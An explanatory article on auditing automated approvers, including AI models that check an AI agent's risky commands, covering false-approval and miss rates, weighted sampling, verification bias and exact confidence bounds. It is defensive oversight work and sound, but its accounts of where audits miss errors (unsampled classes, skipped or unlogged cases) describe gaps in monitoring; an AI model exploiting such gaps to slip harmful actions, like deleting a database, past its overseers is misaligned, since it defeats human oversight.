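# Measuring how often an automated approver is wrong: weighted human audits and confidence bounds

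## What an automated approver is and why its error rate is hard to know

An automated approver is a system that allows or refuses requests in place of a human decision-maker. Organisations install one where requests arrive faster than people can read them, or where people have started to click "approve" without looking. In coding tools, a second AI model may check each risky command that an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) wants to run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one such checker, and *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's counterpart. A social network's classifier leaves a post up or takes it down, and a bank's fraud system authorises or declines a card purchase. Some approvers can also escalate a request to another approver, such as a person,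 as described in *Approvers*, a guide to software from Britain's AI Security Institute. The counts below exclude escalated requests.

An automated approver's logs don't show how often it is wrong, because a log entry records only that the approver allowed a request, not whether it should have. To find out, someone has to go back to the request and judge it again. That person's verdict is called an audit label. Each label takes working time, so an organisation can label only a small part of its decisions. Auditors also make mistakes, but for now we treat their verdicts as correct.

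### False approvals, false refusals and the rates built on them

A false approval is a request that the approver allowed but should have refused, and a false refusal is one it refused but should have allowed. Engineers who think of the approver as a detector of dangerous requests, including Anthropic's, call these false negatives and false positives, respectively. A false refusal delays and annoys the person who made the request, who usually notices at once. A false approval can result in a deleted database and may go unnoticed for weeks.

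Three measures describe how bad the false approvals are:

- The false-approval rate is the number of false approvals divided by the number of all approvals.
- The miss rate is the number of false approvals divided by the number of all requests that should have been refused. It equals one minus recall, which is the share of bad requests that the approver catches.
- The harm-weighted error is the summed harm of all false approvals divided by the number of approvals.

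In a hypothetical month, an approver allows 100,000 requests. Some are high-stakes, meaning a mistake could do serious damage; some are novel, meaning unlike anything the approver has handled before; the rest are routine.

| Class of request | Approved | Wrongly approved | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | 2,000 | 40 | 2% |
| Novel | 8,000 | 80 | 1% |
| Routine | 90,000 | 90 | 0.1% |
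| All approvals | 100,000 | 210 | 0.21% |

In the same month the approver refuses another 1,000 requests, 790 of them rightly. (That leaves 210 false refusals. The match with the 210 false approvals is an accident of round numbers.)

The false-approval rate is 210 out of 100,000, or 0.21%. The miss rate is calculated over only the 1,000 requests that should have been refused. The approver stopped 790 of these and let 210 through, so its miss rate is 21%.

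Calculating harm-weighted error also requires a harm value for each mistake. Suppose a false approval does 100 units of harm in the high-stakes class, 10 in the novel class and 1 in the routine class. The total is then 4,890 units, or about 0.05 per approval. High-stakes requests account for 19% of the false approvals and 82% of the harm. Someone has to choose and defend these harm values, and different values would give a different total.

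### Why a report must name its rate

The same decisions therefore give two error rates, 0.21% and 21%, and both are correct. A manager deciding how far to trust an approved request needs the false-approval rate. The miss rate is the one to use for a security team assessing how well the approver stops bad requests, or for anyone worried about an attacker who can keep trying.

The false-approval rate also depends on how many bad requests arrive. If half as many came in and the approver were just as good at spotting them, its false-approval rate would fall to about 0.1% while its miss rate stayed at 21%. A company could also lower the false-approval rate without improving the approver by routing more harmless traffic through the system. Overall accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, is an even worse guide. It is 99.6% in the example, but a system that approved all 101,000 requests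 without reading them would score 99%, with a miss rate of 100%.

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the figures that the eight largest social platforms in the European Union published about their automated moderation for the second half of 2025. LinkedIn and YouTube both reported an accuracy of 0.99, but LinkedIn's recall was 0.87 and YouTube's, for user content, was 0.0015. Facebook reported an accuracy of 1.00 and a recall of 0.52. At face value, these recall figures imply miss rates of 13% for LinkedIn, 48% for Facebook and 99.85% for YouTube. The platforms calculated the figures themselves, and the paper found many inconsistencies in their reports, so YouTube's figure may reflect an odd definition more than a filter that catches almost nothing. The accuracy figures alone would have given readers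 no reason to suspect either problem. The recall figures are public because the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) requires platforms to report accuracy, recall and precision (the share of removals that were right) separately.

### Why auditing approvals is not enough

Auditing only the approvals, where most people would start because that is where the damage is, cannot determine an approver's miss rate. The denominator of that rate also includes the bad requests that the approver refused. Checking all 100,000 approvals would find the 210 false ones and give the exact false-approval rate, but it would not establish how many of the 1,000 refusals in the log were right. The miss rate could be anywhere from 17% (210 out of 1,210), if all the refusals were right, to 100%, if none were. Only a separate sample of refusals can narrow that range, and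 a few hundred labels would be enough to estimate the share of right refusals to within about five percentage points.

Refusals are also hard to judge because a refused command never runs. An auditor can inspect the consequences of an approved command, but has to decide what a refused one would have done. Statisticians call this problem selective labels, meaning that an earlier decision determines which outcomes are observed. In medicine, a version called verification bias arises when only the patients whom doctors pick for a definitive test have their diagnosis confirmed. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces work on verification bias back to 1983. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives the example of bail, where nobody learns whether a defendant kept in jail would have reoffended. Accuracy computed from the observed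 outcomes alone may therefore look highest in the cases where accuracy matters most and the high figure is least justified.

### What complaints, reversals and incident logs leave out

An organisation's existing records of things that went wrong are a poor substitute for paid audits, because a mistake enters them only if somebody notices it, recognises it as a mistake and reports it.

Hospitals offer the best measurements of how much goes unreported, because researchers there have compared the reports with an independent review of patient records. *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported* (Christiaans-Dingelhoff, Smits and colleagues, 2011) examined 5,375 records from a stratified random sample of admissions to 14 Dutch hospitals. Nurses screened the records for warning signs, and physicians then identified 498 adverse events, meaning injuries caused by the care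 rather than the illness. The researchers found only 18 of these events (3.6%) in the hospitals' complaints, legal claims and staff incident reports, although the hospitals had received more than 10,000 reports that year. The reported events were not significantly more severe or more preventable than the unreported ones, but with only 18 cases the study could easily have missed a difference.

A later American comparison was less bleak. *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, from the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), traced harm events found in an earlier review by the same office and found that hospitals had recorded half of them. Staff often had not regarded the unrecorded events as harm, or said that recording them was not standard practice.

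Hospital care is too different from approving shell commands for either percentage to carry over, but the gap between them shows how uncertain an estimate based on incident logs can be. With 210 false approvals in a month, a log that recorded half would show 105, and a log that recorded 3.6% would show about 8. Without an audit, an organisation that sees 8 incidents cannot tell whether to multiply by 2 or by 28 to estimate the total.

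Appeals also reveal mostly wrongful refusals, because people whose requests were wrongly approved have no reason to complain. Even wrongful refusals are covered unevenly. In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, Davy points out that willingness to appeal varies a great deal between people and groups, and compares the missing cases to the "dark figure" of crimes that nobody reports to the police. Some platforms nevertheless based their published error rates on appeals. According to Zornetta (2024), in *Is The Digital Services Act Truly A Transparency Machine?*, TikTok gave as its error rate the share of videos and advertisements that it restored after an appeal, which left out wrongful removals that nobody contested.

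The number of successful appeals understates the number of errors, but the success rate of appeals usually overstates the error rate, because people contest the doubtful decisions. The European Commission reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed internally. Courthouse News reported that Appeals Centre Europe, an outside body that hears such disputes, reviewed more than 1,400 decisions not to remove reported hate speech and overturned 70% of them.

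Reversals raise the same difficulty in software. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that lets some code changes into Meta's products without a human reviewer. Adams and colleagues judge its safety by how often engineers later undo a change and how often a change causes a production incident. RADAR's reversal rate is a third of that for other changes, and its incident rate is a fiftieth. This is decent evidence that RADAR has not caused a wave of outages, but it is a weak measure of RADAR's error rate. RADAR takes only changes that already look low-risk, so a careless reviewer given only those changes would also look good, and Adams and colleagues do not treat the comparison as causal. Engineers undo a faulty change only after noticing the fault, and they may never notice a security hole that causes no visible problems. Adams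 and colleagues also count reversals against all 535,290 changes that RADAR reviewed, of which it landed 331,720, so the result would not be a false-approval rate even if engineers had noticed every fault.

### What a uniform audit of 1,000 approvals can show

The alternative is to have people check a random sample of decisions, chosen with probabilities the auditor knows in advance. In the simplest version, every approval has the same probability of selection. Because selection doesn't depend on what people notice or find annoying, the share of errors in the sample equals, on average over many possible samples, the share among all approvals.

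Any single sample may still be unrepresentative by chance, and a confidence interval shows how far off its estimate might be. A 95% confidence interval is a range the auditor computes from the sample, using a method that captures the true rate at least 95% of the time over many repeated samples.

If the true rate is 0.21%, an audit of 1,000 of the example's 100,000 approvals will find 2.1 false approvals on average. The chance of finding none is 0.9979 to the power of 1,000, or about 12%, because all 1,000 approvals drawn must be good. So roughly one audit in eight would find no errors, even though the approver had made 210. About a quarter of audits would find one error, for an estimated rate of 0.1%, and about one in six would find four or more, for an estimated rate of at least 0.4%.

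If the auditor finds two false approvals, the estimate is 0.2%, very near the truth, but the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.02% to 0.7%. In a month of 100,000 approvals, that is between 24 and about 720 false approvals. If the error rate doubled the following month, an audit of this size might well not show it. The auditor would need to check about 7,000 approvals to reduce the margin of error to half the rate on either side.

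The sample contains the fewest approvals from the category where mistakes do the most harm. Only about 20 of the 1,000 audited approvals will be high-stakes, and two out of three audits will catch none of the 40 high-stakes mistakes. Nine hundred of the labels go to routine requests, where 999 of every 1,000 approvals were right.

All this uncertainty carries over to the miss rate. Even if an auditor knew that exactly 790 refusals were right, there could still be between 24 and 720 false approvals, so the miss rate could be anywhere from 3% to 48%.

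Lawyers face this problem when they search large collections for documents relevant to a lawsuit. ACEDS, an association of specialists in that work, gives an example in which software sets aside 100,000 documents as irrelevant. Reviewers sample 383 of them and find that 5 are relevant. The confidence interval for the share of relevant documents in the set is 0.4% to 3%, so the software has missed between 400 and 3,000. To calculate recall, the reviewers must also know how many relevant documents the software found.

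Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, criticize the habit in eDiscovery of describing a sample of 2,400 as having a margin of error of two percentage points. For recall, they write, the real margin is several times larger. In the running example, a uniform sample of 2,400 from all 101,000 requests would contain about 24 that should have been refused, and only those 24 can be used to estimate recall. If the approver had missed 5 of them, the interval for the miss rate would run from about 7% to 42%.

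Auditors could buy more labels, at 7,000 a month, but two other methods are cheaper. The first is to sample unequally. Auditors check a large share of the high-stakes and novel approvals, which make up a tenth of all approvals but account for 57% of the false ones, and then weight each audited case to correct for the unequal sampling. The second is to have a model predict the verdict on every decision, then use human labels on a random sample to measure and correct the model's mistakes.

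## How unequal sampling can still give an unbiased estimate

When an auditor deliberately over-samples risky approvals, they have to know how likely each case was to be sampled and weight it accordingly, because the raw share of mistakes in the sample is no longer an estimate of the approver's error rate. Survey statisticians worked out how to do this weighting between the 1920s and the 1950s, mostly for surveys of farms, workers and households.

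### Weighting each case by its chance of selection

A decision's inclusion probability is the known chance that the auditor draws it. If the auditor draws one in every 1,000 routine approvals and a drawn approval turns out to be false, the auditor counts it as 1,000 false approvals, because it represents itself and 999 others that nobody checked. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting.

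Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, gave the method its general form. (A history published by Statistics Canada, *Sample survey theory and methods*, notes that Narain had proposed the same estimator a year earlier.) Let yᵢ be 1 if approval i is false and 0 if it is right, and let πᵢ be its inclusion probability. The Horvitz-Thompson estimate of the number of false approvals is

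Σ yᵢ / πᵢ, summed over the audited approvals.

Dividing the sum by the total number of approvals gives an estimate of the false-approval rate. If yᵢ is instead the harm from a false approval, the sum itself estimates the total harm.

The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over all the samples the auditor could have drawn equals the true total. Let Iᵢ be 1 if the auditor draws approval i and 0 if not. Undrawn cases add nothing, so the estimate is Σ Iᵢ yᵢ / πᵢ over all approvals. Only Iᵢ is random, and its average is πᵢ because it equals 1 with probability πᵢ. The estimate's average is therefore Σ πᵢ yᵢ / πᵢ = Σ yᵢ, the true total.

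The estimate is unbiased as long as the auditor knows πᵢ for every audited case and no false approval has a πᵢ of zero. The probabilities can even come from a bad risk score (a quick prediction of how likely or how harmful an error is), which makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it.

Suppose the auditor in the running example spends 1,000 labels on 722 high-stakes approvals, 205 novel ones and 73 routine ones, a division explained below. Each audited high-stakes approval counts as 2,000/722, or about 2.8, approvals, each novel one as 39 and each routine one as 1,233. A typical audit finds 14 false approvals in the high-stakes class, 2 in the novel class and none in the routine class. The raw error rate is 1.6%, nearly eight times the true rate. The weighted count is 117 false approvals, compared with a true count of 210. At 100 units of harm per high-stakes error and 10 per novel error,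 the weighted harm is about 4,660 units, compared with a true harm of 4,890.

So the harm estimate is close and the estimated count is off by almost half, although both are unbiased. About 93% of audits with this design find no routine false approvals and usually underestimate the count. The other 7% find at least one, which adds at least 1,233 to the estimate and makes it far too high. Over many audits, the estimates average 210.

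If the auditor draws cases independently of one another, the variance of the estimated count (its average squared distance from the true count) is Σ yᵢ² (1 − πᵢ) / πᵢ over all approvals. Each high-stakes false approval contributes 1.8 to this variance, and each routine one contributes 1,232. The 90 routine false approvals account for 97% of the total.

### Repeated draws and ratio estimates

Hansen and Hurwitz, at the US Census Bureau, developed sampling with unequal probabilities in 1943. The Hansen-Hurwitz estimator is for draws with replacement, in which the auditor puts each case back and may draw it again. Each of the n draws selects case i with probability pᵢ, and these probabilities sum to 1. The estimate is the average of yᵢ / pᵢ over the n draws. A single draw averages Σ pᵢ (yᵢ / pᵢ) = Σ yᵢ, so this estimate is unbiased too.

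Its advantage is that its variance is easy to estimate. Because the draws are independent, the auditor can divide the variance among the n values by n. The unbiased variance estimate for Horvitz-Thompson requires the probability that each pair of cases enters the sample together. Strief and Meeden point out in *Weights and Horvitz-Thompson* that these probabilities can be impossible to compute in practice.

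Drawing with replacement can select the same approval more than once. With 722 draws from 2,000 high-stakes approvals, the auditor would see only about 606 different ones. The standard error for the harm-weighted error in the running example would be 0.0123. The standard error is the square root of the variance, and is roughly how far an estimate typically falls from the true value. Drawing without replacement lowers it to 0.0105. Hartley and Rao (1962), in *Sampling with Unequal Probabilities and without Replacement*, showed the same reduction in general for samples drawn in proportion to size.

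Another variant, the ratio or Hájek form, divides the weighted number of errors by the sum of the weights in the sample, even when the auditor knows the true number of approvals. A ratio of two random quantities is slightly biased, but the bias shrinks in proportion to the sample size, and the variance can be much lower. Strief and Meeden simulated 500 samples of 50 from a population of 2,000. When the measured values rose roughly in step with the selection probabilities, Horvitz-Thompson had an average error of 4.6 and the ratio form had 5.1. When they added 400 to every value, the average error of Horvitz-Thompson rose to 9.0, while the ratio form's stayed at 5.1.

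The reason is that the weights in a Horvitz-Thompson sample rarely add up to the true population size, and any large constant shared by the values multiplies that error. This hardly matters for the share of false approvals, where nearly every value is 0, but it matters a great deal for the share of correct approvals, where nearly every value is 1. If an auditor gives each of 100,000 approvals a 1% chance of being audited and draws 1,030 of them, Horvitz-Thompson puts the share of correct approvals at about 103%, while the ratio form can't exceed 100%. When the auditor fixes the number of audits in each class beforehand, as in the running example, the weights add up exactly to the population size and the two forms agree.

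### Where to spend a fixed number of audits

A group of decisions that the auditor samples at one common rate is a stratum. In the 1920s the standard advice, from the British statistician Arthur Bowley, was to sample every stratum at the same rate. Neyman (1934) showed that this is usually not the best use of a fixed number of interviews, and that the number taken from each stratum should be proportional to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of the values inside it. (Tchuprow had published the result in 1923, but other statisticians found his paper only after Neyman's had appeared.)

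Suppose stratum j holds a share Wⱼ of all approvals, with an error rate eⱼ and a harm of hⱼ per false approval. If the auditor checks nⱼ approvals from each stratum j, the variance of the estimated harm-weighted error is Σ aⱼ / nⱼ, where aⱼ = Wⱼ² hⱼ² eⱼ (1 − eⱼ). One more audit in stratum j lowers this variance by about aⱼ / nⱼ². For a fixed number of audits, the variance is lowest when this reduction is equal across strata, since otherwise moving an audit to a stratum with a larger reduction would help. So nⱼ should be proportional to √aⱼ = Wⱼ hⱼ √(eⱼ (1 − eⱼ)). *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) derives the version without harms using a Lagrange multiplier.

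A request's audit probability should therefore be proportional to its harm multiplied by √(e (1 − e)), the square root of the expected variance of an error. When errors are rare, this square root is close to √e, so a class with four times the harm should be audited four times as often, but one with four times the error rate only twice as often. Labels may also differ in cost, a problem that *On the Determination of Optimum Probabilities in Sampling* (Hansen and Hurwitz, 1949) addresses. With a fixed budget, the same calculation divides each audit rate by the square root of the label's cost, so a request that takes four times as long to judge, and therefore costs four times as much, is audited at half the rate.

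The table applies the rule to the 1,000 audits of the running example, with harms of 100, 10 and 1. The standard errors are for draws with replacement.

| Division of 1,000 audits | High-stakes | Novel | Routine | Standard error of false-approval rate (percentage points) | Standard error of harm-weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | about 20 | about 80 | about 900 | 0.145 | 0.064 |
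| Best for the false-approval rate | 71 | 203 | 726 | 0.124 | 0.034 |
| Best for the harm-weighted error | 722 | 205 | 73 | 0.34 | 0.012 |
| A compromise | 400 | 200 | 400 | 0.154 | 0.015 |

Even the best possible division of audits among the classes improves the estimate of the plain false-approval rate only a little. It lowers the standard error from 0.145 to 0.124 percentage points, as much as 360 extra uniform audits would. The routine class has a low error rate but holds 90 of the 210 false approvals, so the auditor can't neglect it.

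The true harm-weighted error is 0.049 units per approval, and a uniform audit's standard error is larger than that. The best division cuts the standard error to 0.012, and a uniform audit would need about 27 times as many labels to match it. This factor depends on the harm values. It would be 33 if a novel false approval counted as 5 units instead of 10.

However, dividing the audits by harm gives a much less precise estimate of the plain rate than sampling uniformly. The standard error is 0.34 percentage points, about what 180 uniform audits would give. An organisation therefore has to decide which quantity it wants to know before it draws the sample. If it wants both, it can use the compromise in the last row of the table, which is slightly less precise for each quantity than the best division for that quantity. The compromise is close to a uniform audit for the plain rate and four times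 as precise as one for harm.

The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted audits that would give the same precision. For the harm-based division, it is about 27,000 for the harm-weighted error and 180 for the false-approval rate. Many auditors use a shortcut from the survey statistician Leslie Kish, which divides the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of the squared weights. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes its use on Pinterest's dashboards. Here the shortcut gives 90 for both quantities, because it uses only the weights and ignores where the errors or the harm lie. A low value is a useful sign that the weights are very uneven, but it would greatly understate the precision of an audit designed around harm.

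### Dividing the audits when the error rates are unknown

The rule is awkward to apply because it requires the error rates the audit is supposed to find. Neyman therefore suggested a preliminary inquiry. Choi and colleagues use a pilot of ten labels per stratum to estimate the spread, then divide the remaining labels based on that estimate.

A pilot of that size is almost useless when errors are as rare as an approver's. In the running example, nearly three in four such pilots would find no errors, so the auditor would estimate the same error rate for all three classes. The harm values matter more than the error rates for dividing the sample. An auditor who assumed equal error rates and used only the harms would check 541 high-stakes, 216 novel and 243 routine approvals, for a standard error of 0.0133, only 9% above the best. The auditor can refine the division later, using results from earlier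 months.

A pilot also biases the estimate if the auditor averages the pilot and second-wave labels together within each stratum. A stratum whose pilot happened to find no errors gets few second-wave audits, so its average stays close to the pilot's low rate. If the pilot happened to find unusually many errors, the stratum gets many more audits, which pull its average back down toward the true rate. When errors are rare, the overall estimate is therefore too low. Choi and colleagues avoid this by taking the pilot's errors as known and using only the second wave to estimate the errors among the remaining cases.

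In their simulations, taking equal numbers of labels from each group gave a worse estimate than ignoring the groups would have. They audited GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 multiple-choice questions with known solutions, grouped the answers by the model's stated confidence, and repeated each audit 5,000 times. With 200 labels, taking the same number from every group gave a typical error of 4.56 percentage points in the estimated accuracy. Sampling in proportion to group size gave 2.46, and Neyman's division, computed from the true error rates, gave 2.41. A random sample that ignored the groups would have had an error of about 2.8 points. Neyman had warned that a wrong adjustment can increase the variance above that of proportional sampling.

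Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, also found small gains. They simulated human audits of whether AI agents had completed their tasks. A uniform audit had a variance only 7.7% above the theoretical minimum. An audit in two waves, with the second based on a pilot, had a variance 7.6% above the minimum with 20,000 tasks and 1.8% above it with 500,000. Both simulations treated all errors as equally harmful. Together with the running example, these results suggest that unequal sampling is worth the extra effort mainly when some errors are far more harmful than others.

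### Scoring novelty

Auditors give requests unlike any that people have checked a higher probability of being audited, because past audits provide little evidence about the error rate on them. A simple test for novelty is whether the request involves a type of action, such as a command, a tool or a kind of payee, that has never appeared in the audit log. A finer measure is the distance between a new request and the nearest audited one, which software computes by converting each request into a list of numbers, with similar requests getting similar lists. When the developer updates the approver, or the agent whose commands it checks, the old labels describe the previous system, so auditors can treat every request as novel until new labels accumulate.

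None of these tests finds everything. In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost challenged people to find the "unknown unknowns" of predictive models, the cases that a model gets wrong while being highly confident. A risk score built from the model's own confidence misses these cases. Such a search can find errors that no score would have flagged, but it doesn't give an error rate, because nobody knows how likely the searchers were to find any particular case.

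Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, created such a blind spot on purpose. They trained classifiers on pictures of black dogs and of cats that were not black, then tested them on dogs and cats of all colours. The classifiers learned to go by colour and confidently labelled white dogs as cats. To find these mistakes, the researchers had enough labels to check a fifth of the confident "cat" verdicts. Their method sorted the pictures into groups with similar features and similar confidence, drew from every group, and went back most often to the groups where it had found mistakes. It did better than checking the least confident verdicts first. It also did better than checking the pictures furthest from the training data first, even though it lacked that approach's access to the training pictures.

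The method works because errors of this kind cluster, so one confidently mislabelled white dog suggests there are others. Lakkaraju and colleagues note that it also requires recorded features that distinguish the cluster from everything else. Without them, no search does better than a random one. Another drawback for measuring an error rate is that at each step the method picks the most promising group and gives the others no chance of selection.

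### Why every request needs some chance of an audit

If the score can miss whole kinds of error, the auditor needs to give every request a minimum probability of being audited, however safe it looks. An auditor who skipped the routine class would miss 90 of the 210 false approvals every month, and weighting could not correct the estimate because the sample would contain no requests from that class.

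Neyman thought it unwise to leave districts with few workers out of a survey of Polish workers. Workers made up 60% of the people in some districts and 5% in others, but the districts with few workers could together hold as many workers as the rest, and those workers could live in quite different family conditions.

A minimum sampling probability also helps the auditor find dangerous kinds of approval that nobody has thought of, provided they are common enough. Suppose 3,000 of the 90,000 routine approvals are of one such kind. With a minimum of 1 in 1,000, the auditor has a 95% chance of drawing at least one of them in the month. If there are only 300, the chance is 26%, and they may take several months to appear in the sample.

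A minimum sampling probability also limits how much one unlucky draw can distort the estimate. With a minimum of 1 in 1,000, no case can count as more than 1,000 cases, whereas with a minimum of 1 in 100,000, one case could count as 100,000. Ameur and colleagues show that the best division under such a constraint is Neyman's, with low values raised to the minimum and high values capped at 1.

### Auditing a live stream

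An approver's requests arrive one at a time, and the auditor can't wait for the end of the month to sort them into strata. The following procedure works request by request:

1. Once the approver has decided, score the request for likely error, harm and novelty, using only information that is available at that moment.
2. Multiply the score by a constant chosen to fit the label budget, raise the result to the minimum if it is lower, and cap it at 1. This is the audit probability.
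3. Draw a random number between 0 and 1, and send the request to an auditor if the number is below the audit probability.
4. Log the probability and the outcome of the draw immediately, for the requests that escaped as well as for those that did not.
5. Have the auditor judge the decision without seeing the score, which could sway the verdict.
6. Count each verdict as one divided by the logged probability, and add up.

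The auditor may change the scoring rule as results come in. The estimate stays unbiased as long as each request's sampling probability depends only on the past and on the request itself, not on the verdict to come. But an auditor who wants to stop when the figures look good needs the special intervals described in the next section.

Drawing items independently makes the number of audits slightly unpredictable. In the running example, if 1,000 audits were planned, the actual number would typically differ by about 27. Dobi and colleagues keep the number fixed by giving each item a random key, which tends to be smaller for items with larger sampling weights, and selecting the items with the smallest keys. They store the cut-off so that they can later calculate approximate inclusion probabilities.

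Adding hand-picked cases is the most common way to spoil such an audit. Suppose an engineer adds ten suspicious routine approvals to the 73 drawn at random, and five prove to be false. If an analyst gives each a weight of 1,233, like the random ones, the estimate rises by more than 6,000 false approvals. The analyst may still count the five errors with a weight of 1 each, as long as the random draw covers all the other approvals.

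Choosing typical cases is no safer than choosing suspicious ones. Neyman describes how the Italian statisticians Gini and Galvani chose 29 of Italy's 214 districts to match the country on known characteristics, but were dissatisfied with the resulting estimates. He showed that their method relies on a straight-line relationship between the known characteristics and the unknown one. When he plotted income against the birth rate, one of the known characteristics, the line was far from straight.

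Failing to record the sampling probabilities is nearly as damaging. Suppose an approval entered the audit with a probability of 1 in 100 and nobody logged that probability. By the time an analyst computes the estimate, the developers have retrained the risk model, and the new score implies a probability of 1 in 20. The analyst counts the case as 20 approvals when it should count as 100.

Zero probabilities usually arise by accident. The scoring service times out and the request never enters the draw, or somebody adds a filter that passes only scores above a threshold. Dobi and colleagues keep unscored items in the draw by giving them a typical score, such as the day's median. Auditors who skip the hardest cases create the same problem after the draw, because those cases have no real chance of being audited even if the log records a nonzero probability.

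Some audits are designed to correct errors and shouldn't double as measurements of the error rate. In *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026), a reviewer intercepts the AI system's doubtful decisions to keep the share of uncorrected errors under a limit with as few reviews as possible. Because the reviewer sees mainly doubtful decisions, they will find many errors, and the share of errors among the reviewed cases is not the system's error rate. To measure that rate as well, an organisation can review a random sample of the decisions that the reviewer would otherwise have let through.

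### Auditing refusals to obtain the miss rate

Sampling approvals and refusals at different rates can badly distort the miss rate. Suppose an auditor reviews all 1,000 refusals, perhaps because users complain about them, and a uniform sample of 1,000 approvals. In a typical month, the audit finds 790 right refusals and 2 false approvals. Dividing 2 by 792 gives a miss rate of 0.25%, but the true rate is 21%.

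This is verification bias, which *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* illustrates with the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy, the definitive test, only if a man's PSA is above a threshold. Few men whose cancer the blood test missed get a biopsy, so a calculation from the biopsied men alone makes the blood test look better at finding cancer than it is.

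Begg and Greenes proposed the standard correction in 1983. For each test result, it applies the disease rate among verified patients to the unverified ones. For the approver, 2 false approvals among 1,000 audited approvals imply 198 more among the 99,000 unaudited ones. The corrected miss rate is 200 divided by 990, or about 20%. Counting each audited approval as 100 gives the same answer, so the correction is a form of inverse-probability weighting. *Partial Verification Bias Correction Using Inverse Probability Bootstrap Sampling* (Arifin and Yusof, 2022) applies the same idea by resampling the verified patients, with those from rarely verified groups more likely to be picked.

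In medicine, the correction assumes that verification is unrelated to the disease once the analyst has allowed for the test result and the other recorded information, as *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* explains. A doctor who orders a biopsy because of something that isn't in the file violates this assumption. A random audit doesn't need it, because the auditor chooses the selection probabilities and then uses them to pick cases at random.

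To estimate the miss rate, the auditor also samples refusals, logging the probability of drawing each one, and computes two weighted totals, F for false approvals and R for correct refusals. The miss rate is F / (F + R). If some refusals are more likely to be audited than others, for instance because a user appealed, the weights correct for this as long as unappealed refusals can also be drawn. Replacing the counts with amounts of harm gives the share of all attempted harm that got past the approver. Both shares are ratios of estimates, so they have the small bias that such ratios carry.

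The larger problem is noise. Simulations in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* showed that the corrections fail when a test has few false negatives, and the approver's audit shows why. If the auditor had found one false approval among the 1,000 instead of two, the corrected miss rate would have been 11%, and if the auditor had found four, it would have been 34%.

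Extra labels on refusals do almost nothing to improve the estimate of the miss rate. If the auditor uses 100 labels on refusals and divides 900 among the approvals to best estimate the false-approval rate, the estimated miss rate has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, and uncertainty about refusals accounts for less than 1% of the variance. Halving that standard error would take more than 4,000 labels, nearly all of them on approvals.

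## How to put a bound on the error rate when few errors are found

The standard errors given so far use the true error rates, which a real auditor doesn't know. The auditor has to estimate the uncertainty from the few errors the audit found, which makes the usual margin of error unreliable. Most organisations need an upper confidence bound, a number computed so that in 95% of audits it is at least as high as the true error rate.

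### Why plus or minus 1.96 standard errors fails

Suppose the auditor in the running example checks 800 high-stakes, 120 novel and 80 routine approvals and finds 16, 1 and 0 false approvals, respectively. Each false approval counts as 2.5 in the high-stakes class and as 67 in the novel class. The weighted estimate is 40 + 67 + 0, or about 107 false approvals, which is about half the true number, 210.

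The usual 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which assumes that estimates from repeated audits would follow a bell curve. The standard error from this sample is 67, so the interval runs from below zero to about 238. It contains the true count only because the audit found one error in the novel sample. About 28% of audits with this design would find no errors in either the novel or the routine sample. Those audits would give an estimate of about 40 and an interval that ends at about 60, less than a third of the true count.

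The formula estimates each class's variance from the observed error rate p, as p(1 − p) divided by the number of audits. With no errors, that is zero, so the formula treats 80 clean routine audits as proof that the other 89,920 routine approvals are clean. But if the class held 900 false approvals, 45% of samples of 80 would contain none of them. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, point out the same problem in small tests of language models, where the estimated uncertainty in a model's score is zero if it gets every question right.

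Accountants ran into this problem decades ago, because most entries in a company's books are correct. The National Academies' *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing* reports a study by Neter and Loebbecke, who drew 600 samples of 100 items from each of several populations built from real accounts. When 0.5% of the items were wrong, 95.4% confidence intervals contained the true value in only 21% to 31% of samples. Larger samples improve coverage, but slowly. In simulations by Frost and Tamura with 1% of items overstated, the true error exceeded the interval's upper limit in 49% of samples of 100 and 14% of samples of 800, compared with the intended 2.5%.

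The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly redrawing from the audited cases, does not solve the problem, because redrawing from 80 clean cases always gives 80 clean cases. *Empirical likelihood and audit sampling* warns that the bootstrap may perform poorly when most errors are zero, and Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, advises against it for AI evaluations with fewer than 100 items.

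### The exact bound and the rule of three

The Clopper-Pearson bound avoids the bell curve by working backwards from the result. If the auditor finds k errors in n audits, the 95% upper bound is the error rate p at which the chance of finding k errors or fewer would be exactly 5%:

Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ = 0.05, summed over j from 0 to k,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases out of n. The bound can fall below the true rate only if the audit found so few errors that the chance of a result that low was under 5%.

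When the audit finds no errors, the equation reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For the 80 routine audits, the bound is 3.7%, or about 3,300 false approvals among 90,000. The true number is 90, but the sample alone can't rule out the higher figure.

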